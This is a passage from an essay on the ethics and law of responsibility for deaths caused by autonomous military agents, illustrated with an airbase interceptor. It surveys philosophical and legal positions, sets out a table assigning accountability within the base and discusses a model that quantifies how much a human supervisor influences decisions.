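The Kabul strike is evidence about military discipline, not about autonomous weapons as such. It still counts against the gambit because the gambit relies on that discipline. The officer might blame herself, and Chomanski accepts that this matters, but it gives the victims' families little reassurance.

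Chomanski sees an opposite danger if the safeguards did work. People would blame officers for harm that a weapon caused but not for harm it could have prevented, so officers might leave a life-saving weapon unused. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1980s, a team there was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, although reviews then averaged more than two and a half years. The team's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because of how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. Chomanski admits that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators.

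### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow considers the designer, the commander and the machine one at a time. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that people can be responsible together. If politicians and commanders deployed a weapon that they knew or should have known was unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew it was unpredictable share that responsibility. Miller therefore concludes that unpredictability does not excuse the designers or the commander, and that there is no gap in moral responsibility, even if there is a gap in legal responsibility.

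Miller's example is a strike by a remotely piloted drone. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, the drone's crew study video of him from several angles, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each does only part of the work, but they are jointly responsible for the killing. He adds that armed forces can attach duties to particular roles, and that doing so partly creates new moral responsibilities. If the airbase makes the perimeter operator responsible for checking the sensors every evening, a missed check becomes that operator's fault.

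The example is easier than the difficult cases because everyone in it was working towards the man's death. When an agent hits something nobody meant it to hit, everyone involved may have acted reasonably. The engineer who wrote the camera software might not have known that a weapon would use it. Shared responsibility can also disappear in practice when each person blames the others. Clear roles help, but only for failures that somebody thought of when assigning them.

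Miller doesn't think that finding someone responsible makes a weapon acceptable. He assumes that lethal weapons are wrong if no person can intervene once they are active. Yet he also suggests that such a weapon might be justified if it has a small warhead and the country using it faces a threat to its existence, as Ukraine arguably does, so it is unclear how firmly he holds the assumption.

### Exercising control beforehand

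Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues against the claim that the commander lacks control. The commander can control a weapon by deciding in advance where, when and against what it will operate, even if she cannot reach it afterwards. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, control depends on people being in the policy loop.

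Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises its targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving tractors. She can also choose a weapon with a shorter range, or require several sensors to agree before it fires. Together, these limits narrow what the weapon could do to something close to what she intends. Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending".

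Mistakes are still possible. Wood compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not where every fragment goes.

Wood is more worried about decision-support systems, which he calls "will-offloading", because people may simply accept their recommendations. Experiments would have to show how often people defer to machines, but if Wood is right, requiring a person to press "approve" does not guarantee that anyone is responsible. Sparrow saw the same problem in 2007. He thought that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, but he doubted that a pilot was responsible for an attack if software had wrongly labelled the target as an enemy.

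Wood's argument holds only if the people using the weapon are competent and act in good faith, and the weapon does not learn in the field. The last condition excludes the machines that most worried Matthias, so Wood has shown how to avoid the gap but not that it could never arise. That may be enough for a commander, who can refuse a weapon that doesn't meet the conditions. But Wood grants that controlling a weapon is different from controlling the outcome. A commander who set sensible limits is responsible for the risk she took, but it is arguable whether she is to blame for a death that those limits failed to prevent.

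### Blaming the institution

In the 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that accountability gaps come from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and are not inherent in the technology. For example, an armed force might field a system before anyone understands its limits, or let officers treat a confidence score as permission to strike. Filler calls the result a "moral car wash", in which leaders pass a decision through layers of software until the violence feels technically authorised instead of their own. On this view, a weapon's autonomy cannot by itself remove people's responsibility for what the weapon does.

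Filler compares the commander to the captain of a US Navy ship, who is responsible for the ship even while she is asleep. If the crew negligently causes a collision, the Navy may remove her from command although she was not on the bridge. But the Navy can do this because the post comes with that condition. Removing her holds her accountable without showing that she is morally to blame, since she might have trained her crew as well as anyone could. Filler partly accepts this, since he says that leaders lose their commands for failing to build responsible organisations, not for every failure. His argument also risks being true by definition, because if every accident counts as proof of a bad institutional choice, no accident could show that a gap in responsibility came from the technology.

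Filler is more persuasive about what commanders must know beforehand. They must be able to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, and they must not use a system in a setting where nobody can reliably understand it. He gives the example of software trained in cities that flags certain behaviour as hostile. The same behaviour may be ordinary in the countryside, and whoever relied on the software without considering the difference is at fault. Filler and Sparrow would both forbid the use of a truly inscrutable weapon, but Filler would easily find someone to blame if a commander used it anyway.

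He also thinks refusing AI can be wrong. If a tightly constrained system would spare civilians, a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process accepts harm she could have avoided.

### Two conditions for control

Much of this disagreement depends on what control means. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions:

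- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, and that person has a proper moral understanding of it.

A system can meet the tracking condition but not the tracing condition, or the reverse. Suppose the airbase commander forbids fire near people, and a paraglider drifts towards the base. An agent that holds fire is tracking her reason for the rule. An agent that measures only speed and size might shoot, which would fail the tracking condition even if she had approved those measurements herself. The agent that holds fire would still fail the tracing condition if the only engineer who understood why it did so had left the company and the shift supervisor knew only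 which button to press.

As Wood reports, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven thought autonomous weapons would probably fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or respond to enough of the morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood objects that this standard is too strict for a machine. Someone might set an office thermostat to suit himself, forgetting that a visiting colleague falls ill in cold rooms. The thermostat doesn't respond to the colleague's needs, but the person who set it still controls it and is at fault for forgetting. International law has also never required weapons to respond to reasons.

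One answer is to apply the tracking condition to the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. A commander who keeps Wood's anti-tank weapon away from farmland makes that arrangement respond to her reason for protecting farmers, even though the weapon has no information about farming. A well-run unit could meet the condition under this reading, which is close to Wood's own view.

### The medical drone

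Suppose the airbase receives a warning of a drone attack. The shift supervisor switches the interceptor to automatic for twenty minutes, as her orders allow. The agent's instructions forbid it to fire at drones that broadcast the local hospital's code. But the receiver that picks up these codes has frozen, and it reports that it is working while passing nothing on. Neither the manufacturer's tests nor the base's had shown this fault. A hospital drone carrying blood flies past, and the agent detects no code. It shoots the drone down, and a patient who needed the blood dies.

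| Position | Who is responsible | What follows for delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | The receiver's manufacturer, or nobody if reasonable care could not have found the fault | Use the agent, but prepare for harm that is nobody's fault |
| Sparrow | The commander, as with a stray shell, if the agent is merely unpredictable; perhaps nobody if it really chooses its targets | Do not delegate lethal decisions to an agent that really chooses |
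| Moral gambit | Whoever knowingly accepted the risk beforehand | Delegate only non-lethal uses, with an informed volunteer and working safeguards |
| Miller | Everyone who knew or should have known that the agent might misfire in this way, jointly | Assign duties to roles first, and keep someone able to intervene |
| Wood | The people who set the limits, for the risk they took | Delegate within narrow limits, to competent users, with no learning on duty |
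| Filler | The chain of command, if it ignored a foreseeable danger | Delegate if commanders can reasonably foresee the effects, and count the cost of refusing |
| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | Someone who understood how the agent would treat a missing code, if there was such a person | Do not delegate until the agent responds to the reason for sparing medical flights |

Responsibility is clearest under the gambit, because the volunteer is responsible even though nobody foresaw the fault. The gambit might apply here even though the patient died, because Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose, and this interceptor is meant to destroy drones, not people. But they would also expect the base to have reduced the risk of accidental deaths as far as possible.

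For Miller and Filler, a lot depends on what "foresee" means. Nobody foresaw that this receiver would freeze in this way, but receivers are known to fail, so someone should have asked what the agent would do if it stopped receiving codes. If nobody asked, the death is partly the fault of those whose job it was to ask, and there is no gap. Wood would reach a similar verdict if the commander could easily have put the hospital's flight path off limits and didn't.

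Suppose instead that the team did ask, installed a second receiver and tested both, but the same hidden fault froze both at once. Then it is hard to say that anyone deserves blame, and the volunteer's promise looks like an agreement to be punished for bad luck. Sparrow could accept this as an ordinary accident of war. If that is right, the base still owes the hospital an explanation, but it need not stop using the interceptor just because no one is to blame.

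The verdict changes again if the receivers never failed but the agent had learned, over several weeks of hostile flights, to ignore the hospital's code, perhaps because enemy drones had sometimes copied it. This case is much closer to Matthias's lift, since neither the manufacturer nor the supervisor chose the rule that led to the patient's death. The commander can avoid that situation by having the agent's learning switched off before each shift and personally approving any changes to the agent. If she leaves the learning on, she has at least chosen to take the risk.

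## Assigning responsibility to the members of the team

A court does not have to settle whether responsibility gaps exist before it tries someone over a death that an autonomous agent caused. It needs a defendant, a rule the defendant may have broken, and evidence of what the defendant did and knew.

Suppose the airbase is in a country at war. The agent mistakes a light aircraft for an attack drone and fires the interceptor, killing the civilian pilot. Investigators might look at the operator watching the sky, the shift supervisor, the base commander, her legal adviser, the official who approved the agent, its developer and the state. They would have little precedent to go on. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that no one had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

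### The operator and the shift supervisor

The most serious charge would be an unlawful attack on civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The United States and Russia are not members of the court, so their soldiers would mostly face national courts.

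A prosecutor must first show that the accused launched the attack. The supervisor switched the interceptor to automatic at nine o'clock, and it fired fourteen minutes later. Bo cites the international lawyer Paola Gaeta, who finds it unclear whether an attack caused by a software failure counts as the user's act. One can fairly argue that it does, since courts have held people who set trap guns guilty of shooting whoever opened the door.

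The operator only watched a screen, so the charge against him would be that he failed to stop the shot. Bo expects more charges of this kind as people's work shrinks to supervision. The prosecutor would have to prove that the operator had a duty to intervene, and the time and means to do it. It would be very hard to prove this if the missile hit six seconds after the alert appeared.

Responsibility also depends on a person's state of mind. Heller (2023) writes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that if someone deliberately set the agent to shoot at civilian aircraft, the order or the program would probably leave a trace. But an honest mistake about the target is a defence, even if it was grossly careless. Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks an ambulance, genuinely believing it is a tank.

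Recklessness lies between intent and honest mistake. It means knowing of a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. Suppose the supervisor had read a test report showing that the agent often confuses light aircraft with large drones at dusk, but still switched it to automatic at dusk on a day when she knew the local flying club was out. She would be reckless even though she didn't want to hit an aeroplane and didn't know that she would.

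Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Heller reads the Rome Statute as requiring intent and knowledge, except for command responsibility, but notes that recklessness sometimes suffices under customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. Bo cites a stricter 2008 ICC decision, on two Congolese militia leaders, as requiring direct intent.

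In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and its investigators concluded that there was no war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. A prosecutor who accepted recklessness as enough for a war crime would have had to ask what risks the crew and their superiors knew they were taking.

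The main worry about a recklessness standard is that it could criminalise lawful attacks, because every officer who fires near civilians knows some may die, and the law often permits the attack anyway. That worry is manageable if the offence covers only unjustified risks. The argument for recklessness is stronger with autonomous weapons than with rifles, because the people who switch them on will hardly ever want civilians dead. Bo expects courts to move towards asking what risks the user knew about and could foresee.

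Military law also punishes ordinary carelessness. A British serviceman commits an offence by performing a duty negligently, and American law has a similar offence of dereliction of duty. The supervisor at dusk is much more likely to face a charge like this than a war crimes trial. The danger is that the charge falls on whoever was closest to the incident. Bo reports research on aviation accidents in which pilots kept taking the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

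### The base commander

If the commander ordered the attack on the aircraft, she could be directly liable like anyone else. She could also be liable for what her subordinates did, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out what a prosecutor must prove against a military commander:

1. She was a military commander, or effectively acted as one.
2. Forces under her effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
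3. The crime resulted from her failure to control those forces properly.
4. She knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to.
5. She did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress it, or to report it for investigation and prosecution.

This standard is much lower than the one for the supervisor, because under the words "should have known", negligence is enough. A civilian superior, such as a company director, must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The crimes must also concern activities under the superior's effective responsibility and control.

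A commander who sends out a badly tested machine may be negligent, but command responsibility also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a crime requires a guilty state of mind. Heller reports that nearly all scholars, whether they support or oppose autonomous weapons, agree that a machine therefore cannot count as the subordinate. He names Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias as exceptions because they believe a machine can have the required mental state. The commander's duty to punish also fits machines badly, since retraining a machine deters nobody.

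So if the pilot died through an honest mistake by everyone involved, there was no crime, and the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. She can be guilty if someone used the agent to commit a crime. For example, the supervisor might have deliberately set it to fire at civilian aircraft after the commander had ignored two complaints about the supervisor doing the same thing.

The prosecutor might not have to name the culprit. Heller cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment on the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, which required the prosecution to prove only that the culprits belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. Heller therefore thinks autonomous weapons create a new gap in command responsibility only in the rare case where someone is guilty, but nobody can identify him and his group is outside any military or civilian chain of command.

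Some writers would extend command responsibility to cover autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) recommends holding commanders liable if they knew or should have known that a system was likely to commit violations and did nothing. That duty is sensible, but Article 28 as written does not impose it where no person commits a crime. In *Command Responsibility*, the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller (2021) uses the doctrine more modestly, as a model for defining meaningful human control. A state can adopt a commander's duties to know, prevent and report without treating the machine as a criminal.

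These cases are difficult even with human subordinates. The ICC convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 over murders, rapes and looting by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

### The legal adviser, the approving official and the developer

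An adviser who tells the commander that an attack is lawful does not launch it, so the usual route to liability is complicity, which requires the prosecutor to show that the adviser knowingly helped with a crime. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Rudolf Lehmann, the German high command's chief lawyer, for his part in drafting criminal orders. Lehmann knew what the orders were for, whereas an adviser who misreads a test report and gives bad advice in good faith has committed no war crime, though the army may discipline her.

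The official who approved the agent is less directly connected to the death. Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, and Gaeta has suggested that if this duty also binds the individual reviewers, a serious breach might make them criminally responsible. Bo treats this as an open question. Causation would probably be hard to establish, because the official may have relied on someone else's tests when approving the software last year, and the supplier may have updated it twice since.

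A developer can know more about a weapon's flaws than the people who use it. Heller imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know about this flaw, but the programmer had seen it in testing. Heller says the programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting, so there is no responsibility gap. This is doubtful, because a person normally aids a crime that someone else commits, and on Heller's account the officer committed none. The Rome Statute also requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and the programmer may only have wanted to meet a deadline.

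Developers may also have finished their work years before the war started, which makes it harder to connect what they did to an armed conflict. Fraud or breach of contract would often be easier to prove than a war crime. If a supplier hid a test result that the contract required it to disclose, the state can sue over that.

### Do autonomous weapons leave a larger gap?

Heller, a law professor who also advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, accepts that autonomous weapons will cause some deaths for which nobody can be prosecuted, but he denies that this is a reason to ban them. Soldiers also kill civilians by accident, as when wind carries a bomb off course or a frightened soldier mistakes a child's stuffed animal for a grenade. Nobody is criminally liable for such mistakes either. Heller thinks the lack of accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if they make unaccountable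 errors more often than soldiers do.

He also thinks that having many people behind a machine can help a prosecutor, because an engineer may have known of a flaw that the officer did not. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance if it does so again.

Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, rejects the comparison. Armies mostly use AI in combination with people, so human and machine errors cause each other. For example, an engineer might label the training data badly, the software might then propose the wrong building, and a hurried officer might approve it. It makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine made that mistake. There are also few reliable figures on how often soldiers get targets wrong. Bo's main objection is that the existing lack of accountability is not inevitable. Bo wants courts to reconsider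 what counts as launching an attack, what the accused must have known and what caused the harm.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) grants that Bo is right to ask how people and machines work together and that statistics on human error are a legitimate concern, but replies that psychologists have learned a good deal about how stress, fatigue and bias distort soldiers' judgment. The state that wants to use the weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation. Heller's reply is mostly about accuracy, though, and leaves Bo's questions about how to allocate criminal responsibility largely unanswered.

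Heller has the better argument about a ban. If two methods leave equally many deaths unpunished, the lack of punishment is no reason to prefer either. But the number of attacks also matters. Suppose soldiers make ten blameless fatal mistakes in 1,000 attacks and machines make five. If the machines' speed leads the army to carry out 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, the number of blameless fatal mistakes rises from ten to fifty. Bo's argument is more useful to a commander who has already decided to use the agent, because she can use it to identify the engineers, trainers and approvers whose decisions she would otherwise overlook.

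### The state and its contractors

A state can be responsible for the pilot's death even if nobody on the base is guilty of anything. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches its obligations, and it must then make full reparation. The acts of its armed forces count as its own, even when those forces exceed their orders.

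The Lieber Institute article describes a problem with attribution when a weapon acts unpredictably and nobody directed the particular act. Attribution seems the easier problem, since soldiers bought the agent, switched it on and gave it a missile. Proving a breach is harder, because a state that took every feasible precaution may have broken no rule even though the agent hit the wrong aircraft.

The pilot's family would also struggle to find a court to hear their case. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. Foreign courts usually have to dismiss a suit because of state immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state's official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts even for Nazi war crimes. Even if a case went ahead, the state could keep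 the agent's design and training data classified.

The best-known case of this kind involved a computerised air defence system called Aegis. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the US government and several companies that had worked on the ship's weapons. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992. American law bars suits over the combat activities of the armed forces in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

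Contractors have another defence in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a drowned Marine pilot argued that his son could not escape from a helicopter because the hatch opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives contractors a reason to disclose faults. It is less clear what counts as a precise specification for software that learned its behaviour from data.

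Courts do sometimes hold contractors liable. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis who had sued in 2008 over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, where the company had supplied interrogators.

### Paying without proof of fault

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in a 2016 article that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, meaning that they would pay whether or not anyone was at fault. Her 2022 article *War Torts* called for an international system in which states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict from lawful as well as unlawful acts, whatever the weapon. Criminal trials would continue alongside this system.

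States have accepted strict liability before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million.

Armies at war cause damage far more often than satellites fall on people, however, and governments that resist binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to agree to open-ended payments. A rich state might also treat compensation as the price of killing civilians. Under Crootof's 2016 version, states would pay without fault for autonomous weapons but not for artillery, so they might choose artillery even where it would kill more people. The 2022 version avoids this by covering both, but it would cost much more and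 so be harder to agree on.

Under a no-fault payment scheme, the family would still have to show whose missile hit the aircraft, which can be difficult when both armies use similar drones. The payment also would not tell them what went wrong. The essay *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* argues for a related mechanism that would impute accountability when no individual can be held to account and the forensic evidence is unreliable. Either scheme would be better for victims than the present position, in which payment depends largely on a government's goodwill.

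Making the agent itself liable has found little support. Companies can be held liable as legal persons, but they have assets to seize and directors to prosecute. An agent has no money, so any compensation would come from a fund that people had paid into, which amounts to insurance. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" with responsibility for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter that this would let manufacturers escape responsibility, and by 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea.

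### A British model

Because courts may never settle who was responsible, it is more important for the armed forces to decide beforehand who will be accountable. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, is meant to do this for every military use of AI, from personnel software to weapons. Under the directive, the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour. The chain of governance must name a person responsible for each factor that contributes to that behaviour, such as the correctness of the training data. Project teams must also analyse how they divide functions between people and AI, to make sure that "there is no accountability gap".

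Each major part of the defence ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that suitable checks and roles exist. The people in charge of medium- and high-risk projects must tell the RAISO about them. Projects need more senior approval the more ethical risk remains after precautions. The organisation can approve minor and moderate risks, while major ones go to defence-wide committees. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

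When AI moves from development to operational use, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability arrangements, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk. If the system's operating setting changes, they must check again who controls it and who answers for it.

However, a RAISO would not be accountable for the shot that killed the pilot. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) says these officers do not certify systems or take direct responsibility for deploying them in operations. By then, 17 organisations had appointed RAISOs, and the report describes the ministry's progress as "at a formative stage". Suppliers need not appoint a RAISO, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*. JSP 936 is therefore a good model for the people who approve and transfer an agent, but a base needs its own list for the people who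 use the agent.

Australia's rule is closer to what a base needs. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for the actions and outcomes of AI-enabled functions. This officer can delegate authority but stays accountable, and everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution. The rule makes it harder for a senior officer to shift blame to an operator.

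### Writing the assignment down

Before switching the agent on, the airbase commander should name who will authorise it, supervise it, be able to stop it, maintain it and answer for it. One person can hold several of these roles, but some combinations are unwise. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, guidance for Australia's civilian government, recommends that the people responsible for using an AI system's output, monitoring its performance and governing its data should not all be the same person where feasible.

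The airbase team has no engineer, so the supplier maintains the agent and the commander approves each change.

| Function | Authorises | Supervises | Can stop it | Maintains | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Base commander | Perimeter operator | Perimeter operator, or anyone beside the vehicle | Supplier | Shift supervisor |
| Classify intruders | Base commander | Perimeter operator | Perimeter operator or shift supervisor | Supplier | Shift supervisor |
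| Classify drones | Base commander | Perimeter operator | Perimeter operator or shift supervisor | Supplier | Shift supervisor |
| Fire an interceptor | Base commander sets the limits; shift supervisor chooses the mode within them | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor or perimeter operator | Supplier | Base commander |
| Isolate the network | Base commander, who also lists the exempt systems | Network operator | Network operator or shift supervisor | Supplier | Shift supervisor |
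| Report | Base commander | Network operator | Base commander only | Supplier | Network operator |
| Any function during a shift change | Outgoing supervisor, until the incoming one signs | Outgoing supervisor, until the signature | Either supervisor | Nobody; maintenance waits | As above, with the outgoing supervisor in the supervisor's place until the signature |
| Any function while on loan | Both commanders, in writing | Borrowing unit's supervisor | Borrowing unit's supervisor; lending commander can recall the agent | Supplier, if the contract covers the new site | Borrowing commander for its use; lending commander for what she disclosed |

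The commander answers for the interceptor because she decided that it could fire without approval and accepted the risk to people nearby. The supervisor must still explain why she chose automatic mode that evening. The network operator, who has no role in launches, keeps the log so that neither the supervisor nor the perimeter operator can alter the record of their own decisions.

Each person named in the table needs the power to carry out the responsibility assigned to them. If the perimeter operator can stop a launch only by ringing the supervisor, the table is wrong, and the operator will take the blame for something he could not prevent. The commander can test this by telling each person to stop the function during an exercise and timing how long it takes. Listing the supplier means little unless the contract requires it to report faults promptly and give investigators access to the software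 and its data.

The table can show a court that someone had a duty, though it does not make anyone guilty of a crime. A signed list of known faults can show what the signer knew. Officers may therefore be tempted to sign for as little as possible, so the commander should fill in the table herself and leave no box blank.

Shift changes need special care because a function can keep running while each supervisor thinks the other is in charge. At the airbase, the interceptor returns to approval mode ten minutes before the handover. The outgoing supervisor reports each function's mode, any faults and any temporary limits. The incoming supervisor repeats these back, signs and records the time. If a supervisor falls ill, a deputy named in advance takes over, and the interceptor stays in approval mode until the deputy has signed.

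Signing does not remove responsibility for earlier mistakes. If the outgoing supervisor drew the firing zone wrongly at 5:50 p.m. and the agent fires at 6:10, the outgoing supervisor remains responsible for the error, and the incoming supervisor must explain why she accepted the zone.

Suppose a supply depot 40 kilometres away borrows the agent for two weeks. The depot has a different list of friendly drones, a public road runs past its fence, and nobody there has supervised an interceptor. The airbase commander should lend the patrol and classification functions but lock the launcher until the depot has trained supervisors and the responsible authority has approved the launcher's use at the new site. She gives the depot's commander the limits, known faults and test results. The depot's commander accepts the risk in writing and fills in a new table with the depot's own people. *Law at the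 Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry in which accountability can be transferred only by a signed amendment, which would be too slow for a shift change but suits a loan.

When a commander lends an AI agent to an ally, another state's law also applies. Under JSP 936, a RAISO who shares British AI with a partner should check as far as possible that the partner will use it in line with British policy. The check is compulsory for foreign AI coming into British service. The airbase commander would need approval from a higher authority before lending the agent to an allied unit, because two base commanders cannot settle by a promise to each other what either state owes to a victim.

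When the agent comes back from the depot, she should treat it as a new delivery, because the depot may have added drones to the friendly list or changed the patrol limits. Otherwise, her own supervisors would be responsible for settings they had never seen.

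## Checking that the supervising human really decides

Holding the shift supervisor accountable for a launch is fair only if she could have changed what happened. The airbase's responsibility table gives her the power to stop the interceptor, but it can't show whether she has the time and information to use that power, or whether she ever does. If she approves everything the agent recommends, her sign-off briefly delays launches without affecting which ones happen.

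### Measuring the supervisor's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to put a number on what the human contributes. Their model compares two amounts of uncertainty. One is how uncertain the outcome is to someone who knows nothing about the machine's part in it. The other is how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who knows everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. Whatever uncertainty remains must come from the human, so the human's causal share is:

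Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, such as firing or holding fire. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. It is the sum of p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, with the sign reversed, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The share runs from 0, when the machine's part fully determines the outcome, to 1, when the machine's part makes no difference.

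Suppose the airbase agent recommends firing in half of all alerts and holding in the other half, and the supervisor follows either recommendation 98% of the time. Outcomes also split evenly between fire and hold, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome with 98% confidence, which leaves −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits, of uncertainty. Since the total is one bit, her share is also about 0.14. If she followed the agent only 70% of the time, her share would be about 0.88.

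Her share of 0.14 comes from changing 2% of the decisions, not 14%. The measure also doesn't show whether she was right to change them. A supervisor who overrode the agent at random 30% of the time would also score 0.88, and one who tossed a coin for every launch would score 1. A supervisor who always did the opposite of what the agent recommended would score 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could still predict the outcome.

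An excellent supervisor can also get a low score. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and she corrects exactly those mistakes, she scores 0.14, the same as a colleague who overrides 2% of recommendations at random. The model measures the supervisor's influence, so a reviewer needs another way to find out whether that influence improved the decisions.

Douer and Meyer also use the model to predict a person's share before anyone fields a system. In their example, an autonomous weapon classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and a person makes the final decision. They assume that the person is rational, knows how good the machine is and wants the same results as its designers. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share drops below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, because a rational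 person would nearly always defer to the machine. The share is the same whether the person must approve each attack or can only veto it, but the model ignores time pressure, which is often the difference between the two in practice.

They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They argue that as machines improve, armed forces will have to choose between letting the machines act alone and limiting their use, because keeping a person in the loop for appearances exposes that person to blame and brings very little benefit.

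That conclusion follows if the person and the machine are doing the same job. But the supervisor may know something the agent can't detect, such as that the hospital has just phoned to say a drone is coming. She may also have to judge whether stopping a drone is worth the danger to people underneath, which is a different task from telling targets from other objects. In the model, people rely less on a machine when its designers disagree with them about how bad different mistakes are. With a machine three times as good as the person, a large disagreement raises the person's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. So the model is a good argument against having a person repeat the agent's work, but a much weaker one against having a person do a different part of it.

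*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) partly addresses the problem of random overrides by adding a separate score for how reasonable a single decision was. In the paper's example, a warning system reports a danger. The probability that the danger is real is 72% based on the warning alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and 8% when the two are combined properly. The person ignores the warning, and the danger turns out to be real. The decision still scores 1, the highest possible, because it was the best choice given the information available. Heeding the warning would have scored almost 0.

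To calculate this score, someone has to put numbers on the outcomes. Douer and Meyer give +10 for a correct decision, −10 for a false alarm and −20 for a missed danger. The score is e raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the expected value of the best one, so it depends on the scale of the payoffs. If all the payoffs were a tenth as large, ignoring the warning would still be the best choice by the same proportion, but heeding it would score 0.2 instead of almost 0. An investigator could use the method to organise an inquiry into a launch, but the result would depend on how many points someone had assigned to a civilian's death.

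### Testing the model on students

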